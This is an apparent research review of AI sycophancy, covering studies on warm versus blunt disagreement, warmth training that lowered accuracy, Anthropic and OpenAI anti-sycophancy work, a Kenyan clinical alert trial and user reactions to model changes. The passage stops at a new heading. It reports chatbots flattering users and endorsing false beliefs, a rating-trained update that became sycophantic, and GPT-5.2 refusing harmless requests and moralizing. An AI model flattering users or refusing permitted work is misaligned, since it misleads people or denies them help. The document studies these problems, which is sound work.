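In Cox and colleagues' study, the polite chatbot made people less angry and they found it more persuasive, though some found it boring. It didn't make them stop and think significantly more than the other chatbots did. The researchers didn't ask about trust. They also varied more than politeness, because the direct chatbot told people that they should not do what they intended, while the polite one often just suggested something else. People may have been less angry at the polite chatbot partly because it often didn't criticize their plans.

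Two other experiments controlled the arguments more strictly, and neither found that a friendlier or better-matched style helped. In the first, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people learned about an invented city where experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared points for everyone. A warm style, with greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question", made the assistant less persuasive when used alone. When the assistant also tied its explanations to people's jobs or hobbies, warmth did not make it less persuasive, but the combination was no more persuasive than the plain version.

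The warm style made no detectable difference to people's decisions, and the researchers found no sign that it influenced them by raising trust. With every version of the assistant, most people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. However, they had no opinion about the city before the experiment, so changing their minds risked little embarrassment.

The second study, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), had 240 people rank three shares as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, assigned without regard to the participant's own, so only about one person in six would have fully agreed with it at the start. Adapting the AI's style to the participant's personality did not reliably change the rankings. It also made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the AI, liked it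 or wanted to use it again. More people reconsidered their ranking when the AI adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values (59.2%, compared with 35.0% when it did not). Their opinion of the AI stayed about the same.

None of these experiments tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it contradicts their existing views politely than when it does so bluntly.

### When compliments make agreement look fake

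In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adapted to the user's view, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. The other two presented both sides whatever the user thought. Within each pair, one version paid compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

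The table shows how authentic people found each version on a seven-point scale.

| | Adapted to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed less genuine when it came with compliments. One participant compared the complimentary, adapting chatbot to a "yes man", and 26 people who used it expressed similar doubts. People were more inclined to believe the chatbot when it agreed in a neutral tone. One of them thought it had agreed because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars", although it would have agreed just as readily with the opposite points.

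Sun and Wang conclude that adapting to the user lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised trust when it was neutral. Their evidence is indirect because they don't report average trust for the four versions. Instead, they estimated how much each version changed perceived authenticity and how strongly authenticity was associated with trust. The interaction between tone and stance was also small (*p* = 0.033), and people barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

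These results are encouraging for a chatbot that is kind but doesn't give in. Many people whose chatbot complimented and agreed with them were suspicious of it, while one person whose chatbot complimented them but kept presenting both sides liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". But the chatbot that presented both sides stayed neutral and never told anyone they were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether compliments would make people trust one that did.

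Even with resistance this mild, people whose chatbot kept presenting both sides felt more annoyed and looked harder for flaws in its answers than people whose chatbot adapted (a combined score of 2.75 versus 2.09). The chatbot's tone made no significant difference to this.

### Can a model sound warm and stay accurate?

A person can easily write the acknowledging reply to the shopkeeper, but a company needs a model that will write such replies to millions of people. Training a model to be warm may change its answers as well as its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbots' answers to be warmer without changing their meaning. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on general knowledge,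 common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models on all four tests. The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 percentage points, below the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they're right.

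Most of the gap remained when the user had expressed no opinion, so reluctance to contradict people can't explain all of it. To check whether the training had simply damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Telling models to be warm, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but less consistently.

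Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes these declines. They trained three models on about ten times as many conversations from the same source, and included a version trained on the original answers, which had not been made warmer or colder. Training on the original answers often lowered test scores as much as training on the warm ones. For example, Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell by nine points either way, and its maths score fell by 14 points with the original answers but rose slightly with the warm ones. They argue that the models got worse because the training conversations were unlike the tests.

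Their control shows that training on these conversations can harm a model without any added warmth. But it doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study weren't harmed, and another of their results suggests that warmth does some harm. They trained the same three models on examples closer to the tests, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task: direct for maths, firm when a user wanted agreement and warm for emotional support. The models trained to be warm throughout lost 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models stick to their answers under pressure. Of the models trained to suit their tone to the task, two lost 6 to 8 points and one gained 20.

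Matching the tone to the task therefore seems safer than using a warm tone everywhere, but it doesn't eliminate sycophancy. Even in the case Shi and colleagues describe as the largest improvement, Llama avoided siding with the user in only 9.6% of test questions, up from 3.7%. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

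### Warmth can help wrong answers too

A friendly manner that makes people accept good corrections may also make them accept bad ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, which people could check online, and three of the six were wrong. Half the participants saw the answers in a neutral style, and the rest saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and "Amazing question!" at the start.

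When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm (*p* = 0.030). They didn't get significantly fewer of these questions right, perhaps because some people who rejected the chatbot's answer chose another wrong one. Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect on agreement when the chatbot was right, though this narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). So people may have accepted more of the warm chatbot's answers, right or wrong, without becoming worse at telling which were right.

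If so, a warm manner is useful only if the chatbot is usually right when it disagrees. The flood-barrier experiment also casts doubt on whether warmth reliably increases agreement. Emojis and praise may suit an answer to a trivia question but seem out of place in an argument about public money.

### Do people dislike the manner or the contradiction?

The rewritten Reddit comments are the best evidence that people object to how disagreement is expressed. Rewriting hardly ever changed the verdict, but it made the replies far more welcome. Anger at the direct chatbot's dietary advice also supports this. So do the political experiments, in which people's enjoyment depended mainly on validation, while one-sided facts did more than validation to make their attitudes extreme.

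Other evidence suggests that courtesy leaves much of the problem unsolved. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people trusted the opposing chatbot least. After a correction for multiple tests, they did not rate its communication significantly lower in quality than the other chatbots', so their distrust doesn't seem to have come mainly from how it talked. In the experiment with shares, people whose first ranking was further from the AI's judged its advice less correct, even though they moved further towards it. When Cheng and colleagues gave people warm or machine-like replies about a conflict, people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that agreed with them, and warmth did not reduce this difference.

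The two explanations are also hard to separate because people can experience contradiction as bad manners. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people found the objective chatbot less respectful than the others, although it had been instructed to be respectful. It may have been curt. But according to politeness theory, telling someone they are wrong threatens their public self-image however carefully the speaker does it, so a chatbot can reduce the offence but not remove it.

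Rudeness probably lowers users' trust in a chatbot that disagrees with them by a large amount, and the disagreement itself lowers trust by a smaller amount even when the chatbot is polite. As an invented example, suppose people rate their trust in a polite, agreeing chatbot at 5.5 out of 7, a polite, disagreeing one at 5.0 and a blunt, disagreeing one at 4.2. Courtesy then recovers 0.8 of the 1.3 points that blunt disagreement loses. But a company whose chatbot is already polite would see its rating fall from 5.5 to 5.0 when it began to disagree, and could not recover the loss by adding courtesy.

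Researchers could measure these effects by having chatbots agree or disagree with people about their own plans, either politely or bluntly, while giving the same reasons in both styles. Some plans should be sound and others flawed, so that the results also show whether courtesy helps people accept good objections more than bad ones. The researchers would then need to see which chatbot people chose to use the following week without being paid.

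## When should an assistant disagree, and how can it be trained to?

A chatbot's pushback should be calibrated, meaning that it should disagree as often and as firmly as the likelihood and seriousness of a mistake justify. If it never objects, users are left with their mistakes. But even a polite objection wastes the user's time if the user was right, and constant objections, like those of the devil's advocates described earlier, don't help users tell which of their ideas are bad. Calibrated pushback requires a chatbot to judge when the user is probably wrong, but many methods of making chatbots less agreeable just make them harder to persuade, even with good evidence.

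### A simple rule for objecting

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a user describes a plan, and the chatbot estimates a probability *p* that it contains a mistake. If it does, the user takes up the objection with probability *q* and gains a benefit *b*. If the plan is sound, the objection has a cost *c*, because the user spends time checking it or gives up a good idea. Any objection also causes some irritation, *k*. Objecting does more good than harm on average when

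*pqb* > (1 − *p*)*c* + *k*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*qb* + *c*).

The table shows how sure the chatbot should be before it objects, if *c* is 4 and *k* is 1.

| Chance that the user takes up a sound objection | Modest benefit (*b* = 10) | Large benefit (*b* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 21% |
| 10% | Never worth objecting | 36% |

A chatbot should warn a receptive user about a 10% chance of a dangerous drug interaction, but not about a 10% chance of a poor restaurant choice. With people who rarely listen, it should save its objections for serious mistakes. Unfortunately, some of those people may need correcting most. Anything that makes users more likely to accept good objections, such as clearer reasons or a good track record, lets the chatbot object more often.

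Asking a question can be worthwhile even when objecting isn't. If asking "How many months could you live on your savings?" does a user with a sound plan 1 unit of harm, compared with 4 for an objection, the threshold for a receptive user falls from 56% to 33%. This assumes people heed questions as readily as statements.

The rule applies only to objections the user didn't ask for. A chatbot can keep a small doubt to itself, but it shouldn't call the plan brilliant, and it should give its opinion if the user asks. The threshold also depends on whose interests count. A company that added its own risk of losing an irritated customer might raise *k* from 1 to 3, which would raise the threshold from 56% to 78%. Its chatbot would then leave out some mistakes the user would have wanted to know about.

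The right threshold for disagreeing probably differs between people. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an unfinished MIT project that will test this. The researchers vary how far a chatbot shifts its answers towards the user's beliefs and, separately, how much it flatters and reassures. They also ask people how confident they were beforehand, since someone who already relies on AI too much may need different treatment from someone who ignores it.

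### Why a good detector can usually be wrong

Even a chatbot that is good at spotting mistakes will raise many false alarms if its users are rarely wrong. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong claims and mistakenly objects to 10% of correct ones.

| Out of 1,000 claims | If 20% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to wrong claims | 160 | 40 |
| Objections to correct claims | 80 | 95 |
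| Share of objections that are right | 67% | 30% |

If the benefit is as modest and the user as receptive as in the earlier example, objecting is worthwhile in the first case but does more harm than good in the second. A company could easily miss this if it tested the same chatbot on a set of claims where half were wrong, because 89% of the chatbot's objections would then be right.

The company could make the chatbot more cautious. If it caught only half of the wrong claims but objected to just 1% of the correct ones, 72% of its objections would be right even if only 5% of claims were wrong. However, it would not object to the other half of the wrong claims.

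Real models can raise far more false alarms than this. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, wrote ten descriptions of clinical research methods, each with one serious flaw, and a corrected version of each. They had models from OpenAI and Anthropic review them 4,200 times in all. The models passed a flawed description as sound in only 3 of 2,100 reviews. But Anthropic's model recommended major revisions to 14.5% of the corrected descriptions, and OpenAI's to 48.8%. These rates were substantially higher in the companies' consumer apps.

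If one in five real studies had a serious flaw, and the models objected to every flawed study, about 63% of the Anthropic model's objections would be right, compared with 34% of the OpenAI model's. Some of the corrected descriptions may have had other weaknesses, but the gap between the two companies' models remained when the researchers excluded the descriptions that the models flagged most. Asking for a review also invites criticism, so false alarms may be rarer in ordinary conversation.

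### A selective assistant in Kenyan clinics

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, displayed a yellow box on her computer advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a sign of a heart defect through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed it (NPR, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

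*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In the new version, GPT-4o reads the notes each time a clinician finishes a section and grades what it finds as green, yellow or red.

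The table shows what each colour means and how often independent doctors found an error in visits that ended with that colour, including visits where the clinician couldn't see the alerts.

| Final colour | What the clinician sees | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A check mark | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | A bell to open or ignore | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | A pop-up to acknowledge before continuing | 46.2% | 68.1% |

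The colours therefore helped predict errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not in the choice of tests. A green check mark didn't guarantee that a decision was correct, and reviewers found errors in fewer than half of the diagnoses that ended in red. But the reviewers often disagreed with one another, which would make any alert look less accurate than it was.

Penda worked hard to decide when its system should interrupt clinicians. At first the system gave red alerts for missing details in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda set these thresholds by giving the model written explanations and examples of each alert colour.

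Timing mattered too. Penda considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Even after all this tuning, AI Consult's first check of at least one part of the notes still came back red in 45% of visits at the start of the study.

### Fewer errors, but no proven benefit to patients

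Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that about a third of visits to clinicians without AI Consult contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. An assistant has many more mistakes to correct in such a setting than with users who seldom make them.

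Clinicians needed help and encouragement to act on the alerts. In the first month, those who could see red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as the other group, who couldn't see them. Penda then fixed delays in the software, had respected colleagues explain the tool, and showed clinicians how their responses compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts, because the share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

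The clinicians who answered a survey liked being corrected in this way. All 36 said that AI Consult improved the care they gave, and 75% said it did so substantially, though 21 others with access didn't answer. Clinicians also rated individual responses, and 94.5% of the ratings were positive. But they rated only one response in eight, and the responses included green check marks as well as objections. Some clinicians complained of too many alerts, and the median visit took 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without AI Consult.

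OpenAI funded this study and its staff helped analyse it. The reviewers judged care from written notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later trial that measured patient outcomes. They again randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was also compatible with a small increase (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08). NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in failures,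 although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI Consult.

The notes did improve. The odds that experts rated the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had AI Consult, and the increase was about the same for the treatment plan. Failures were so rare that, according to one of the researchers, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

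Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. But clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4%. If partly followed advice counts as half, clinicians followed about 48% of it, close to the receptive user in the earlier example. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that it is seldom wrong. People will apparently tolerate many unhelpful objections when a missed problem could be a child's heart defect.

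### Instructions and rephrased questions

AI Consult only looks for problems, whereas a general chatbot has to find them while also helping with everything else. Developers have tried several ways to make general chatbots more willing to mention problems. The easiest is to tell the chatbot not to be sycophantic. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found a better method, which starts from how the user speaks.

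The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then reworded each as statements of the same claim. For example, a user might ask whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, state that they do, or claim to be convinced that they do. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. The answers showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question but more when the user made a statement, especially when the user claimed to be convinced.

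The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. The table gives their estimates of sycophancy, where zero is the average across the conditions they compared and lower is better.

| How the model handled a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it as written | 1.13 |
| Answered it with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rephrased it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
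| Answered a question rephrased by another model | −0.55 |

The last method probably works best because the model that answers isn't given the user's belief. It therefore can't detect that a user is convinced of something dangerous, or address the user's reasons for believing it. The questions had no clear answers, so the results don't show that rephrasing makes chatbots more accurate. Dubois and colleagues didn't test how users react, but they warn that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could make a chatbot seem less caring when someone needs support.

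A developer can also make the chatbot begin its reply with "Wait a minute". A language model generates each word based on the words before it, and an objection follows that opening more naturally than praise does. The drawback is that the chatbot may also object when the user is right.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also have unexpected effects. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models debatable questions with a hint that the answer was yes or no. Adding the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" reduced the hint's influence on some models. But it made Llama 4 Scout follow the hint more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to contradict it.

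Having the models reason through the opposite case worked better. The model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the reverse, worked out an answer from general knowledge, and then replied. This reduced the influence of the user's suggestion to near zero for most models. Claude Haiku still tended to contradict the user. It answered yes less than half as often when the user was certain the answer was yes as when the user was certain it was no.

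### Training on the conversations that go wrong

Developers can also train a model to disagree without being reminded. In an early study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), researchers trained models on artificial examples so that a user's opinion would influence their answers less. The training worked best when they removed examples containing claims the model couldn't judge for itself. This makes sense, because a model trained to contradict claims it can't judge would learn to disagree whether or not the user is right.

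Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training aimed at sycophancy in personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

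Relationships were also the subject on which users argued with Claude most, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users objected to what it said and 9% where they didn't. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

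Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

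Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else changes between models. The test was also deliberately hard, so it doesn't show that the everyday rate of sycophancy about relationships fell by half from 25%. And the classifier measured whether a model was willing to disagree and hold a position, so a model that disagreed too much could have scored well.

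We learn little from the study about users' reactions beyond how often they argued. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards. Someone who stopped replying may have taken the advice or gone to another chatbot.

### A less agreeable model can be a stubborn one

Newer models show how a company could reduce sycophancy without teaching a model when to disagree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on factual questions, each paired with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. In half of the questions, the model's answer was wrong and the claim was right.

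| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted the reliable source's claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |

Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy. But it largely ignored the textbook too, even when the textbook was right, and it distinguished less between the two sources than Sonnet 5 did. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. This drop was closely correlated with the drop in deference to the user (*r* = 0.87 for the leading models).

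The researchers suspect that models give in to users partly because they treat any claim in a conversation as evidence and give unsupported claims too much weight. Telling models that only an independent grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed a user's false claim, so they don't seem to be doing it to please the user.

There may be limits to what developers can achieve by altering a model's internal workings. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that two such changes together closed 74.9% of the gap between a model's sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour. But when Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of internal connections that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

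Other models resist only when users use certain words. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on choices with two reasonable options, such as calling a cat Luna or Willow. Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user said "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked "Is Luna the better choice?" Newer models agreed less, by 28 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The average drop nearly disappeared when the plain question mentioned both names, so it depends partly on which question is used for comparison.

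The user's preference still influenced these models. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the plain question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Models also agreed far more with "maybe?" than with "right?", although neither word makes Luna a better name.

A company that tested its chatbot only with prompts ending in "right?" might conclude that it had eliminated sycophancy, or even that it had gone too far and made the chatbot preachy, as some users complain. To find out whether the chatbot's pushback is calibrated, the company would have to test it with users who are right and users who are wrong, and vary both the evidence they give and the way they talk.

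## Where do users abandon assistants that challenge them?

Even a chatbot that disagreed only with good reason might lose users to a more flattering competitor. The experiments described so far can't show how likely this is, because they asked people whether they would return or paid them to continue. Companies can see how often real users come back, but they publish little of this data. The public evidence suggests that an agreeable chatbot gets better ratings and may bring people back more often. Users also protest when a company replaces an agreeable chatbot with a less friendly one. There is much less evidence that these users leave, and many of their complaints aren't about being contradicted.

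### The update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

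Before the release, OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' ratings. It chose the ratings, and later said this was "the wrong call".

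Four OpenAI employees told The New York Times that users in the trial were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). This is the most direct public evidence that a more agreeable chatbot keeps more users. But the reporters give no figure, and engineers had also been working on the model's memory and its abilities in science and coding. People may have returned for those improvements rather than the flattery.

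The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the release, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update once everyone had it. One mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

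The people who complained were not necessarily the kind of people who had liked the update in the trial. They could also see what the chatbot was telling others, which trial users couldn't. Someone who hears that her idea is brilliant may enjoy the praise until she finds out that the chatbot also praised soggy cereal.

OpenAI withdrew only some of the flattery. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to preserve improvements in maths, science and coding. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback.

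### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o for most users, and people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also resented having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%).

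Some users disliked how GPT-5 treated them, and one accused it of "consistently deflecting blame, ignoring user emotions". But people who lose a familiar companion without notice have reason to be angry even if its replacement agrees with them just as often. The protest therefore can't show how users would react if a company kept the same model and only made it more willing to disagree. The posts also came from just 381 accounts.

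*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a broader set of 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots. It compares posts about each company's models before and after a release. The table shows the percentage-point change in the shares of positive and negative posts.

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What people discussed more |
|---|---|---|---|
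| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime and censorship, along with praise for the technology |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Lost features, the forced upgrade and worse or inconsistent performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, faults and Grok's human-like personality |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |

Reddit users received GPT-5 worse than any other OpenAI model in the study, but they received DeepSeek R1 even worse, largely because heavy demand kept making it fail. They seem to care a great deal about whether a chatbot works and whether they can access it. They complained that GPT-5 broke their writing and coding routines, as well as that they had lost a friend. Opinion partly recovered when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less, not because they became enthusiastic.

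### Did the protesters leave?

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the #Keep4o protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to interpret, a language model classified only 2.32% as mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another company's chatbot or reaching GPT-4o by other means. Lai also found few stories of people moving to another service, though one person wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini."

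These figures don't show that few people left. People who post under #Keep4o are asking OpenAI to keep a model, which makes sense mainly if they want to stay. Those who have already cancelled their subscriptions have less reason to post, and those who just used ChatGPT less may never have posted about it.

Lai suggests that some users stayed because they thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so another company's chatbot couldn't replace it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. If this is right, the users most attached to a chatbot may protest the loudest when it changes but be slow to leave, at least while they hope the company will reverse the change.

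OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. When it announced the removal two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because only paying customers had regained access and they had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Still, most people with access apparently didn't select it on a typical day.

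The second removal set off the largest wave of posts in Wu's study. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune, attributed the anger partly to the newer model's colder personality. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested users' complaints that GPT-4o's successors were "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". As its title indicates, it did not find that the newer models had lost empathy. Users may have noticed some other change and described it as coldness.

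### Contradicted, lectured, misread or refused

By early 2026, users were complaining instead that GPT-5.2 Instant, the model most people used in ChatGPT, was preachy. OpenAI announced the model's replacement that March in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and acknowledged that the old model had refused harmless requests, opened its answers with "overly defensive or moralizing preambles" and made unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions and emotions.

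Someone who says a chatbot "argues with everything" could mean any of four things. The first example in the table is invented, and the others are based on OpenAI's announcement.

| Complaint | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Being contradicted | A user describes a business plan, and the chatbot says it will probably lose money. | Better reasons, if the objection is sound, or no objection if it isn't |
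| Being lectured | A user asks a question and has to read a warning before the answer. | Leaving out the warning |
| Being misread | A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the chatbot assures them that they're "not broken". | Not guessing how the user feels |
| Being refused | A user asks for help with the path of an arrow over a long distance, and the chatbot won't help with hitting a real target. | Refusing only when there is a real danger |

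Only the first complaint is about disagreement. A company could address the other three without changing how often its chatbot contradicts people. In the third example, the chatbot offered comfort, so some of the irritation with GPT-5.2 was a reaction to unwanted reassurance.

Removing the lecturing from an answer can easily remove useful criticism too, as OpenAI's own example shows. GPT-5.2's answer about dating in San Francisco opened with reassurance, then suggested that the user might be "dating inside too narrow a social bubble" or choosing emotionally unavailable people. GPT-5.3's answer attributed the difficulty to the city's culture, timing and chance, and said that dating there is harder for "high-quality people". OpenAI presented the second answer as better because it left out the opening reassurance, but it also left out nearly every suggestion that the user could do something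 differently. This is a single pair of answers, so the two models may not differ in this way generally.

The announcement also reports that GPT-5.3 Instant made fewer false or invented statements than earlier models on subjects such as medicine and law. The rate was 26.8% lower when the model could search the web and 19.7% lower when it couldn't. So a company can make a chatbot both less preachy and more accurate. These tests don't show whether the model became more or less willing to correct its users.

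Some people cancelled their subscriptions over GPT-5.2's tone, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. Reddit users said the chatbot made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information. These anecdotes explain why a person might leave, but they can't be used to estimate how many did, because people choose whether to post.

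OpenAI has continued to adjust its chatbot's manner. Its *Model Release Notes* list an update that made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January 2026 and another that made its tone more measured in February. Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3, the company cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it made GPT-5.5 more natural in everyday conversation. Users can also choose a style, such as "friendly" or "candid", or turn the chatbot's warmth up or down. The notes don't include data on how people responded to these changes or how many use the settings. The Reddit study ends in December 2025, so it doesn't cover reactions to models released after that. A user's warmth setting also doesn't show whether they want to hear fewer objections.

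### Users rated harmful conversations highly

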